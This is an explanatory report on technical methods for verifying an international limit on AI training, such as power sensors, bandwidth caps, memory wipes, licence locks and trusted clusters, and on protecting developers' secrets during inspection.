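
Training produces a strong, slow-moving signal, so a path can follow it and keep a high score. Inference produces scattered peaks, and jumping between them greatly lowers a path's score.

In simulations, the method detected between 96 and 100 per cent of training runs, depending on how much the rhythm drifted, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute periods. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs with no drift but only 23 per cent with moderate drift. The meter can be simple, but it needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second largely removed the rhythm and reduced detection to 32 per cent.

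Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways in which an operator might try to hide the rhythm. Only one hid much from the tracker, and its strongest version concealed up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. Training lasts much longer than five minutes, so the verifier can combine evidence from many periods. After a day, it had caught 87 per cent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent per run. Watching for longer with the same test would have caught almost none of the remaining 13 per cent.

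In an experiment with a small language model, this hiding strategy also needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same loss. The overhead for a model thousands of times larger is unknown.

These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated data. Published measurements support the model of training, but Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. Equipment that smooths a site's power use could also weaken the signal, and the meter would then have to go between that equipment and the chips.

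Other things can produce a similar rhythm, including some large batches of inference and the power controls inside a GPU. Even if the verifier were certain that training had occurred, this would not prove a violation if the treaty allowed training below a ceiling. The verifier would then have to work out the size of the run from the energy total, which is weak evidence. The rhythm is therefore most useful at sites where all training is forbidden.

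### Comparing each chip with a recording of its declared work

A sensor on a single chip can pick up more detail. The verifier can use labelled readings to teach software to recognise training, or it can record readings from the permitted work and raise an alarm whenever the chip does anything else.

Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp took the first approach, using a current sensor, and identified training with 97 per cent accuracy. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent for one form of disguised training that the software had not learned from, but adding a second test raised it to at least 98 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent using readings from the chips themselves, but their worst result on disguised training was 43 per cent. Methods that learn from examples generally have this weakness, because the verifier has to guess in advance how an operator might cheat.

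Kimpson tested the second approach in November 2026. A coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a small model, ran inference, did other work or sat idle. Software then divided the recordings into five-second windows and, without being given any examples of training, learned the patterns of the three kinds of declared work: reading prompts, generating answers and idling.

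It still flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a separate test, Kimpson hid 188 short training episodes among declared inference. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. It caught every episode, typically within three seconds.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for almost all of that time and ran inference for only 29 minutes, so the results are statistically compatible with up to six false alarms an hour while the chip is busy. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 2,300 an hour at a site with 20,000 chips.

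The method depends completely on the reference, the set of recordings of declared work. The software learns what declared work looks like from one part of the reference and uses the other part to set how unusual a window must be to trigger an alarm. Kimpson tested the effect of leaving some kinds of declared work out of one or both parts.

| Reference | Hidden episodes detected | Alarms on declared work | Would the verifier notice? |
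|---|---|---|---|
| Learning part complete | 188 of 188 | One in 8.8 hours | Nothing is wrong |
| Idling missing from both parts | Alarm already on for 164 of 188 | On for 99.97% of idle time | Yes |
| Idling missing from the learning part but present in the part that sets the threshold | 0 of 188 | None | No |

In the second case, the software had no earlier recordings of an idle chip, so it flagged idling as suspicious. This made the monitor useless, but the failure was obvious. In the third case, the idle recordings were included, but they scored as so unusual that they raised the alarm threshold above the level hidden training reached. This happened without anyone cheating, and the monitor seemed to be working because it never raised an alarm.

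Inspectors can test for a broken monitor by running some training openly and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all the open training windows, and the broken one flagged 0.17 per cent. But a monitor can pass this test and still miss training that looks more like the declared work, so the test should use examples that are hard to detect. Kimpson also found that training during the reference recordings can leave the monitor unable to detect training without triggering an alarm, so inspectors would have to supervise the recordings.

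The reference recordings would also have to be repeated. In a rough check, references made from a few minutes of inference on a single day flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. A commercial data centre runs many models under changing conditions, and the reference must cover them all. The experiment used one chip and one model with 168 million weights, so it is unknown how quickly the amount of recording would grow.

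An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. When the chip was doing undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

### Small training runs and encrypted traffic

None of these devices records the calculation itself, so the verifier has to infer what the chips did from traffic or electricity use. Each inference has a margin of error, and a small enough training run could go undetected. In March, the company with 20,000 chips could have performed at most about 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if the most favourable result for the power meter applied to the whole site, the verifier could not rule out a training run using 5.9 per cent of that, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is three times the ceiling in the draft by Scher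 and colleagues. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use about 19 per cent of the site's capacity, which would exceed the margin only if every condition in the table held.

Encryption causes a different problem for network taps. Because the links between Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs are encrypted, a tap on the backend network would collect only unreadable data. Many sites also encrypt traffic inside the building, so the Secure Gateway Device there would have to hash the encrypted traffic.

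Cankaya and colleagues propose that the prover keep the encryption keys, so that a trusted cluster could decrypt selected records once the keys were no longer in use. But a prover who chose the keys could hide information in them, so the prover and verifier might have to generate them jointly. The verifier's equipment would then have a role in protecting the prover's most valuable data. Power sensors work equally well whether or not traffic is encrypted, but they cannot show which model a chip was training or what data it used.

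## Physical limits that keep large training runs out of reach

Network taps, replay and power sensors show what chips are doing but don't prevent the operator from using them for forbidden training. To conclude that the operator can't do such training, the verifier has to restrict the chips themselves. The published proposals limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, how long data can stay in their memory, or how long they can run without approval.

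### Letting tokens through but not gradients

Large training runs use the backend network to share gradients between groups of chips, while inference can mostly do without it. Inspectors would have to remove this network and also cap the frontend network at a speed that is fast enough for tokens but too slow for gradients. Without a cap, by one rough estimate, the frontend can carry about a terabyte per second to and from each rack, compared with about four on the backend.

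Suppose the cap is 10 megabytes per second for each rack, and the developer is training a model with a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, sending one update would take:

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours

Standard training shares an update at every step, which takes roughly 10 seconds, so under the bandwidth cap the chips would spend almost all their time waiting for updates to transfer. The cap would barely affect a rack that answers text prompts, which needs only a few megabytes per second.

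Scher and Thiergart work out a much lower cap, using Llama 3.1 405B as their example. They divide the data centre into pods of 128 H100s, with fast links inside each pod and slow links between pods. Standard training would move 131 gigabytes per second in and out of each pod, while prompts would need at most about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less. They then assume that a developer finds a way to send a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often, so training needs only 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a cap of 125 kilobytes per second, which would make even that kind of training take about 100 times as long. The figure is an illustration, and they say a real limit would need detailed advice from AI developers.

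In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer reaches a similar figure with a different method. Clymer estimates from Google's published traffic that prompts bring about 20 kilobytes per second into a rack with the power of 100 H100s, and so suggests a cap of 100 kilobytes per second.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) measured how much bandwidth training and inference used between two servers with two Nvidia A100s each. Training sent between one and three gigabytes per second from one server to the other. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, around 100,000 times less than the slowest of these training runs. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second and short videos needed less, so both stayed under a cap of one megabyte per second, despite a common worry that they would need as much bandwidth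 as training.

The images would have exceeded Scher and Thiergart's cap even though the test server produced only one every two seconds, and a full rack would produce many more. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting most pods to text and giving extra oversight to the few that generate images or video. Another option is to cap only the data leaving a pod, so that models could receive images but would answer in text.

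A bandwidth cap needs no access to the developer's code, weights or customer data, and the traffic can stay encrypted. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install simple software monitors in a couple of person-weeks. But their monitor runs on the prover's computers, and they acknowledge that the prover could easily falsify its reports. A treaty would need separate equipment that physically restricts the link. They note that Amodo has built a prototype that does this for a single server tray.

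### Training methods that communicate less

Some training methods already need little communication. The best known is DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin used it with 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Each exchange still produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which their monitor easily distinguished from inference. This suggests that inspectors would notice such training, but because the link was uncapped, the test did not measure how much a cap would slow it.

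One rough published estimate puts the slowdown at only about tenfold under a cap of 10 megabytes per second. It starts from Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights whose developers compressed each update to 1/146 of its full size and sent one every 30 steps. If the same method worked for a trillion weights, each group would compute for about five minutes and then spend about 46 minutes sending its update. Under Scher and Thiergart's cap of 125 kilobytes per second, the same arithmetic gives a slowdown of more than 700-fold.

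Nobody has shown that the method would work at that size. Covenant-72B used 20 groups of chips, and a frontier run would need thousands. Its developers also did not train an identical model in the ordinary way, so it is unclear how much the compression reduced quality. The tenfold figure is therefore too uncertain to serve as a forecast, but it is still a reason to set the cap well below 10 megabytes per second.

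Reinforcement learning is harder to limit with bandwidth caps because it consists mostly of inference, which the caps are meant to allow. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of the weights. Scher and Thiergart warn that a cap might not slow developers much if they come to spend most of their computing on generating synthetic training data.

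A bandwidth cap also does not limit training inside a single pod. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 128 H100s would need more than 600 years to perform 10²⁷ operations, but only about seven and a half months to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Bandwidth caps therefore suit a limit near the frontier much better than a very low one. Smaller pods would slow this training, but they would also prevent the ordinary use of large models. Eight H100s, for example, do not have enough memory to run Llama 3.1 405B in its standard 16-bit format.

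Slowing the declared chips also achieves little beyond a certain point, because undeclared chips would still run at full speed. If 0.1 per cent of the world's computing power escapes monitoring, a slowdown of more than about a thousandfold brings little further benefit. If 5 per cent escapes, as Clymer assumes for planning purposes, that point comes at about twentyfold.

### Data centres built only for inference

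Bandwidth caps work better when the whole data centre is arranged for inference. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes pods with only enough memory to run the largest permitted model, and a router that sends each prompt to a random pod. Training needs about six to ten times as much memory per weight as inference. Training a model ten times the permitted size would therefore need the memory of about 60 pods, which would have to exchange intermediate results constantly over slow links. Random routing would make it hard for one pod to reach a specific other pod.

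Lucid Computing estimates that training a model too large for one pod would take at least 350 times as much chip time as usual, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times. Its bandwidth cap is 125 megabytes per second, a thousand times looser than Scher and Thiergart's, so lawful users could transfer far more images. But Lucid is developing the system itself, an AI research tool produced the analysis behind the estimates, and nobody has yet built or attacked the system. The estimates also do not apply to models that fit in one pod, to fine-tuning, or to reinforcement learning within a pod. The design could therefore help enforce a ban on models much larger than today's, but not on models that fit in today's pods.

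Such a data centre would be awkward for some lawful users. A model could not search the web or run a program from inside its pod. It would have to send a request to an outside computer, which would return the result as a new prompt. Lucid Computing expects that ordinary text services could adapt with modest re-engineering, but that debugging, fine-tuning and research would suffer much more.

The operator must also be able to load new models. At 125 kilobytes per second, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that restores full speed for large transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would first send the weights to a server that the verifier trusts, which would confirm that the model was permitted before passing it on. The fast link would then carry only inbound transfers of approved models.

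Inspectors would need cameras and random visits to check that nobody had added a cable or a radio transmitter. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal screen that blocks radio signals. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives some reason to think that strict separation is practical. It describes purpose-built sites with isolated compartments and one-way data links, and concludes that companies could build them now with proven technology. RAND's designs are meant to protect the operator from foreign governments trying to steal models. A treaty verifier would need similar barriers to hold against the operator, often in buildings designed for other purposes.

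### Wiping the memory

A bandwidth cap slows training but does not stop a rack from gradually building up a new model over weeks or months. Regular memory wipes would destroy this accumulated work. Anything that the operator wanted to keep would have to leave the rack before the wipe, through the capped link:

most data that can survive a wipe = bandwidth cap × time between wipes

With a cap of 10 megabytes per second and a wipe every hour, at most 36 gigabytes could survive, less than 4 per cent of a one-terabyte update. With one wipe a day, up to 864 gigabytes could survive, most of the update. Under the stricter cap of 125 kilobytes per second, a daily wipe would leave at most 11 gigabytes. A tighter cap therefore allows less frequent wipes.

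The verifier cannot simply ask the operator to delete everything. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of a method that makes the prover fill the memory with new data and show that the data is there:

1. The verifier sends a random starting number.
2. The prover's computer uses it to calculate a value for every location in memory. Each value is a hash that depends on earlier values.
3. The verifier asks for the values at randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply.
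4. The verifier calculates the same values independently and compares them with the replies.

If the prover had kept something else in one of those locations, it would have to recalculate the missing value before the time ran out. The main processor in Amodo Design's test could calculate about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, and recalculating any one of the stored values would take at least 65,536, so it could reply in time only if it had stored the values. The verifier does not have to trust the prover's hardware, but it needs a reliable estimate of that hardware's speed.

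The extra calculation makes wiping slow. Amodo Design's first version had to calculate about 2,000 values for every one it stored, so filling 130 gibibytes of memory (about 140 gigabytes) would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller sections made wiping much faster. Based on tests on Nvidia H200s, Amodo Design estimates that wiping one compute tray of the newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks.

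Disks are much slower. Amodo Design's one-terabyte test disk had an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160, so filling it took about an hour and a half. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of disk space in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours. Writing to several disks in parallel might shorten this, but Amodo Design has not yet tested it.

Some memory also stays unwiped. The computer needs an operating system and drivers to carry out the wipe, and Amodo Design hopes to reduce these to less than one gibibyte. Disks contain spare capacity that the computer cannot normally reach, possibly more than 100 terabytes in a full rack. Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to wipe the memory in network switches. Clymer calculates that a one-gigabyte model would take up 0.005 per cent of the memory in a rack of 100 recent chips, so a wipe would have to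 cover more than 99.99 per cent to rule out a model of that size. The simplest improvement would be to ban disks from the racks and load approved models from storage elsewhere.

Even without disks, wipes are too slow to use often. A 43-minute wipe would take up 3 per cent of a tray's time if done daily and 72 per cent if done hourly, plus the time needed to reload the model. For now, wipes are more useful as a backup than as the main limit, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives them this role, alongside network taps and recomputation.

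### Chips that need a licence to run

A licence lock makes a chip slow down or stop unless it regularly receives a digitally signed approval. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier issues the approval after checking the chip's workload certificates. Under offline licensing, the operator can deliver the approval as a file, so the chip does not need an internet connection. Engineers could also put the lock in a sealed enclosure around a server.

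The main argument for licence locks is that they could restrict chips that the verifier has never found. The operators of a secret data centre could ignore a bandwidth cap, but their chips would become useless once their licences expired. This works only for chips that have the lock, so inspectors would still have to monitor the factories and track down older chips. The lock must also be tamper-proof, which Baker and colleagues consider a major unsolved problem.

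The protection a licence provides also depends on its length. At the site where 100,000 chips could pass a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, a month-long licence would not protect against a sudden breach. A three-hour licence would, but any delay in renewing it would shut down lawful services. Long licences are more suitable for a limit near the frontier, where a breach would take months.

Whoever issues the licences could also use licence locks to disable a rival's AI industry. This kind of control worried the Chinese regulator in the dispute over Nvidia's H20. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would stop a government from acting alone, but it could let a violator's allies block a justified shutdown.

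Baker and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which the verifier can see licences being issued but cannot veto them. A small, known group of the prover's own chips would approve all licence requests, and the verifier would monitor everything sent to and from that group. If a secret cluster requested licences, the verifier would find out. Sabotaging these chips could leave the prover without licences, so the prover would keep spares in highly secure places.

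This remedy removes the foreign switch but makes the lock much weaker, because a prover that decided to break the treaty openly could go on licensing its own chips. The lock would then help the verifier detect undeclared chips but would not prevent forbidden training.

### How much time the limits could buy

The table compares the limits by how much they would slow a large training run, how much they would burden lawful users, and which new algorithms would make them less effective.

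| Limit | Estimated slowdown | Main cost to lawful users | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB per second per rack | About 10 times, if current low-communication methods work at frontier size | Slow loading of models, little room for video | Smaller or less frequent updates |
| 125 KB per second per pod | About 100 times, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate | Mostly text only | Smaller or less frequent updates |
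| Lucid Computing's pods and random routing | At least 350 times, for a model ten times the permitted size | No tools, debugging or fine-tuning inside pods | Large models made of small parts trained separately |
| Memory wipes | No published estimate | 43 minutes per wipe, plus reloading | Large models made of small parts trained separately |
| Licence locks | Complete stop when the licence expires | Dependence on whoever issues the licences | Methods that need less computing in total |

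Limits on communication and memory work only as long as training needs much more of both than inference does. A licence lock does not depend on this difference, but it needs tamper-proof hardware, either built into new chips or fitted around existing ones.

Clymer judges that governments could securely remove the fast cables and install bandwidth limiters with a year's preparation. But Clymer also thinks that these measures alone, with the prototypes then available, would hardly slow training, mainly because of reinforcement learning. In Clymer's view, any one of three stricter measures would probably make training with current algorithms impractical:

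- accounting for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computing or memory
- wiping memory every few minutes
- recomputing outputs so accurately that less than 0.01 per cent of the traffic could carry hidden data.

Clymer guesses that strict limits could gain at least a year, but this depends on one of these measures working. When Clymer first wrote, nobody had demonstrated any of the three at the level needed, and existing prototypes of recomputation left room for about 1 per cent. In a later note, Clymer was more hopeful that engineers could develop such measures at short notice, and named memory accounting and recomputation as probably workable. The note does not mention memory wipes, and Amodo Design's 43 minutes is still far longer than the few minutes Clymer calls for.

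The guess also depends on AI systems not rapidly inventing new algorithms. Even if the limits delayed the largest models, developers could continue the research behind them through thousands of small experiments, each on a single rack, because only the results would have to pass through the capped links.

Governments could tighten the caps as algorithms improve, but only until the caps begin to interfere with inference. Scher and Thiergart's cap of 125 kilobytes per second is already close to the 85 kilobytes per second that their example needs for prompts. The lower figure allows 17 bits per token, which they think compression could probably reduce to less than one. If so, the cap could fall by a factor of more than ten before it interfered with text inference.

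## Protecting the developer's secrets during verification

Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that a network tap usually collects the content of the traffic, while a bandwidth cap depends only on its amount and speed. Replay, capability tests and audits of training code also need the content. So even a developer that has obeyed the limit may have good reasons to keep inspectors out, as may its government.

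Refusing inspections to protect secrets can end badly, as it did for Iraq. *Verification for International AI Governance* recounts that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in the 1990s because he feared they would learn how his security services worked and that foreign powers would use this knowledge to attack his regime. His fear had some basis, since press reports in 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but American search teams found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion.

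### Transparency against security

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this problem is the main reason arms control is so rare. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but monitoring that reveals too much makes a country easier to attack. If no level of monitoring is both sufficient and safe, the two sides keep arming, even when both would prefer an agreement.

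*Verification for International AI Governance* applies the argument to AI and gives other examples. An inspector who visits a base to count nuclear weapons may also notice how the base could be attacked. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because inspectors would have had to examine civilian biotechnology companies and might have learned their trade secrets. An inspection could also reveal that a country is weaker than it pretends to be.

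Verification exposes fewer secrets when a rival can already see what an inspector would see. Cold War satellites photographed missile silos whether or not there was a treaty, so agreements that relied on the photographs revealed little new. Satellites can also find large data centres, but neither satellites nor spies provide a reliable, continuous view of the computations inside. AI inspections could therefore reveal far more than a rival already knows.

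### How large each secret is

It is much easier to contain a large secret than a small one. If equipment leaks one kilobit (1,000 bits) per second, a model with a trillion weights at eight bits each would take

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 250 years

to get out. The table applies the same arithmetic to other secrets. The sizes are illustrative and count a page as 3,000 characters.

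| Secret | Size | Time to leak at 1 kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Training text of 15 trillion tokens | 30 terabytes | 7,600 years |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 250 years |
| 100,000 lines of training code | 4 megabytes | 9 hours |
| A five-page description of a new training method | 15 kilobytes | 2 minutes |
| A customer's conversation of 1,000 words | 6 kilobytes | 48 seconds |
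| The coordinates of a data centre | 8 bytes | Less than a tenth of a second |

Researchers have compressed weights 16-fold with little loss of ability and guess that 100-fold is possible, which would cut the time needed to leak the weights from 250 years to two and a half. That would still leave time to notice a leak. But a limit of one kilobit per second hardly protects ideas, because it would let through about 3,600 pages a day.

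Baker and colleagues consider a list of data centres less sensitive than a record of their use, because a competitor cannot profit directly from knowing where the data centres are. An enemy could use the list to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Armed forces may still object if they come to see AI chips as crucial to their strength. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests exploring data centres built into shipping containers. The military could move them to undisclosed places, and the verifier could keep monitoring the hardware without knowing its location. The paper also advises governments not to put AI facilities next to secret military equipment, so that later inspections of the chips do not expose the equipment.

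User data raises a different problem, because it belongs to people who are not parties to the treaty. Prompts can contain medical records or classified intelligence, and a developer may have promised its customers not to keep their prompts.

### Pass-or-fail answers

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem. Measuring a warhead's radiation can confirm that it contains plutonium, but a detailed measurement also reveals secrets about its design. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed instruments with an "information barrier". These instruments take the full measurement internally, compare it with agreed criteria and show the inspector only a green or red light.

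No treaty has yet relied on such an instrument to authenticate warheads. It is hard to satisfy both the owner, who has to believe that the electronics reveal nothing else, and the inspector, who has to believe that the green light is genuine. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, three decades of research have not produced electronics that rival states both trust, except for extremely simple chips.

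Confidential computing hardware, a trusted cluster or a zero-knowledge proof could report only whether the model, data and code comply. Baker and colleagues write that the software can also restrict the verifier's tests, for example by letting them run the model but not read individual weights.

A single yes or no carries one bit of information, but a verifier that received 1,000 separate verdicts a day would get 365,000 bits in a year, equivalent to about 15 pages of text. If it had designed the tests to extract the developer's secrets, that information could be valuable.

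A verifier could use test verdicts to send out secrets. One remedy is to combine many tests into one verdict. Another is to limit the number of failures, because a verifier leaking secrets this way would produce many failures unrelated to the treaty. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes agreeing in advance on how many unexplained faults are acceptable. If no more than five of 1,000 tests may fail, there are only about 8 trillion possible patterns of results, so the verdicts together can carry at most 43 bits instead of 1,000.

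If a test returns only a verdict, nobody learns why it failed. Baker and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from a single yes or no to auditors who see intermediate results and design new tests as they go. Human auditors would remember what they saw, so the developer would want to show them as little as possible, or even keep volunteer auditors physically isolated. AI agents could do the same work and have their memory wiped afterwards. But both sides would need to trust them, and Baker and colleagues think it is unclear when the agents will be capable and reliable enough.

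### Trusted clusters

In the version of a trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers so that it can trust the results. The prover controls the space around them to prevent leaks. It monitors every cable that leaves, blocks radio signals, checks what appears on the screens and searches the operators on their way out. A large amount of data can go in, but only the agreed answer should come out. Someone could still bribe an operator, but developers already face that risk in their own data centres.

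The prover can also check the content of the output. If it knows which tests the verifier will run, it can often predict the results, and any other output is a warning sign.

The two sides have to decide where to put the cluster. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* would put it inside the prover's facility, so that confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. However, the cluster's guards and inspectors would then work in a building that the prover controls. *Verification for International AI Governance* instead proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and secure together, and where neither has access to the other's data. This reduces the problem of prover control, but developers would have to send the centre encrypted copies of their most valuable files.

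It is uncertain how tightly anyone could seal such a cluster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, estimates in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) that shielding, filters, sensors and inspections could limit hidden leaks to a few kilobits per second, with components costing less than 1 per cent as much as the monitored cluster.

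That estimate comes from three weeks of research and concerns the opposite danger, a prover that smuggles data out of its own racks. The same barriers should slow leaks from a verifier's equipment, but MIRI's design has not been built, and the estimate leaves out the cost of guards. If the estimate is right, a trusted cluster could protect a model's weights well. To protect training methods, the prover would have to keep leaks far below a kilobit per second or keep any readable description of the method off the cluster.

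### Monitoring equipment that could spy or sabotage

A verification device that sees a developer's traffic would be a good place to hide spying equipment. It could also do damage, especially if thousands of data centres used the same type of device and a foreign government could send a command to all of them at once. The danger depends on what the device does. A gateway that all traffic must pass through could stop the computer's work, while a coil around a power cable could not.

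Baker and colleagues propose several safeguards for the prover:

- Both sides use the same designs, which are as simple as possible and open to inspection by anyone. Engineers from both countries might develop them together.
- The prover oversees manufacture and assembly, scans the finished devices and takes a random sample apart.
- The devices have no internet connection and can send only an agreed kind and amount of data. This makes it harder for the verifier to extract secrets or to send many devices a command.

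Taking devices apart works well against widespread tampering. If the prover dismantles 300 randomly chosen devices and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all devices contain a hidden function. But a spy might need only one compromised device, and if there were one among 10,000, a sample of 300 would have only a 3 per cent chance of including it. The limits on communication are therefore more important, because they also apply to the devices that nobody takes apart. The gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues follows this principle by giving the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives.

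The verifier, in turn, has to worry that the prover will tamper with its devices, which would spend years in the prover's building. The verifier could buy the devices from suppliers it trusts, seal them in tamper-evident enclosures and inspect a random sample. To cheat undetected, the prover would have to make a device produce convincing false reports, which is harder than disabling it. If the prover only disabled the device, the verifier would notice that the reports had stopped.

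Inspectors who check the devices might be spies. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the host country accompany inspectors everywhere. MIRI also suggests inspection teams whose members come from different organisations and watch one another.

MIRI considers letting the verifier take apart some of the prover's own racks to look for hidden hardware. Destroying ten racks, at an assumed $4 million each, would cost $40 million. If a tenth of all the racks contained hidden hardware, those ten would have a 65 per cent chance of including at least one that did. Dismantling is therefore much better suited to small, cheap monitoring devices than to whole racks.

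### Encryption, stored records and secret tests

Some measures that protect a developer's secrets also make verification harder. Encryption, for example, hides traffic from network taps, and the industry is moving towards more of it. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Rubin generation extends encryption to an entire rack. If the developer saved its keys so that a trusted cluster could decrypt the traffic, it would give up the standard precaution of deleting each key after use, which prevents anyone from stealing the key and decrypting old messages.

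Replay creates a similar conflict, because the developer has to keep data that it might otherwise delete, and stored records can leak. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing prompts and answers for a month would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing them. To reduce the risk of leaks, they suggest exempting customers with small amounts of data, letting large customers keep their own records, or deleting everything after a few days if nothing looks wrong. The verifier could also choose a small sample from the hashes, without seeing the data, and the developer would keep only those records.

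Each of these options weakens the evidence. Exempting small customers requires checking that they are small, and those customers might not notice if the developer used a smaller model than it claimed. Deleting records early prevents the verifier from re-examining them later with better software.

Capability tests create the hardest conflict between verification and secrecy. A developer that sees the questions beforehand can prepare the model to give the desired answers, but otherwise it has to trust that the questions won't expose its secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives the example of a verifier that secretly tests whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. A pass-or-fail result could reveal a weakness in the other country's military equipment. Even a strict cap on outgoing data would not prevent this, because the result is a single bit.

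The prover could keep the right to refuse a test, but it would need to know what the test contains to use that right sensibly. Experts from neutral countries might read the questions on its behalf. Another proposal is for the verifier to commit to its test with a hash, then let the prover check the test with a program the verifier has not seen. A verifier that had hidden a question designed to extract secrets would have to risk exposure or refuse a reasonable check in front of other governments. But each checking program loses much of its value once the other side has seen it, and the programs themselves must also be checked. *Verification for International AI Governance* leaves this problem unsolved.

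Another choice is whether to publish the details of a verification system. Publishing them lets outside experts find flaws and gives both sides a reason to trust the equipment, but it may also reveal the gaps to a cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details and keeping others confidential, so that a prover can never be sure it knows about every check.

### Confidential testing in practice

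Baker and colleagues describe a pilot that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and OpenMined. The pilot is evidence that an AI company and a government body can agree on a confidential test procedure and carry it out on existing hardware.

A treaty would be much more demanding than the pilot, whose partners wanted it to work. Rival governments might try to break into the hardware, and would probably succeed.

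Commercial demand may improve confidential computing before any treaty depends on it. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 18 per cent of organisations used the technology in production and another 57 per cent were piloting it. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a 2025 talk, proposes extending confidential computing features to an entire data centre and combining them with access controls and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could check. The operator could then prove to its customers that the site was secure, and use the same equipment to show a verifier what the chips were doing.

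This is a reasonable hope for protection against outside thieves, since developers and verifiers both want that. It does less to resolve their conflict over what the verifier itself may see. Shih and colleagues, who include both Chinese and Western researchers, discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both trust.

### Would it help to publish more?

Developers could also reduce what needs protecting by publishing their training methods. Inspectors could then read the code freely, and a leak of a few pages would no longer matter. The default version of the AI Futures Project's Plan A would make most of this information public, leaving trusted clusters to protect mainly the model weights, which are hard to smuggle out because the files are so large.

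*Verification for International AI Governance* describes several intermediate steps. A developer could register a hash of its training code and let its own country's regulator read the code and publish a judgement. Foreign inspectors would not see the code, but the regulator's reputation would suffer if it were found to have approved a forbidden method. A treaty could also require developers to publish registered code after a few years, or sooner if they wanted to use it for a very large model. The hash would prove that the published code was the original.

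The main objection to publishing better methods is that it would help everyone build more capable models, including people outside the treaty. It would also undermine a compute ceiling, because more developers could reach a dangerous capability without exceeding it. Sharing the methods only with a small group of government experts would reduce this risk, but *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts strong opposition from people who want AI development to be widely accessible.

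If secrets leaked, developers would also lose the advantage they had paid for, and a leading country would lose part of its lead over its rival. Baker and colleagues suggest that the loss could be smaller than it appears for chip designs, because thieves have reportedly already stolen much of that information. This argument is weaker for new training methods, which are most valuable before anyone else knows them.

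Even if developers published their methods, user data such as a hospital's prompts would remain confidential, and armed forces are unlikely to publish how they train their models. Inspectors would still need confidential ways to check these uses, although these methods would have fewer secrets to protect.

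## Combining the checks and deciding whether the evidence is enough

A verifier cannot determine from any single device whether a developer has complied. It will have readings from several instruments, an inventory with gaps and perhaps a report from an employee, and it must judge them together. The table compares the four main technical checks by the questions a verifier has to answer: whether the developer's reports are accurate, whether the reported work is legal, whether declared chips did undeclared work, and whether there are undeclared chips.

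| | On-chip checks | Network taps | Power sensors | Physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | Accuracy, legality, undeclared work | Accuracy and undeclared work, with replay | Undeclared work | Undeclared work |
| Can they address undeclared chips? | Only if chips need a licence to run | No | No | Only if chips need a licence to run |
| Finding supported | No violation | No violation | No violation | Out of reach |
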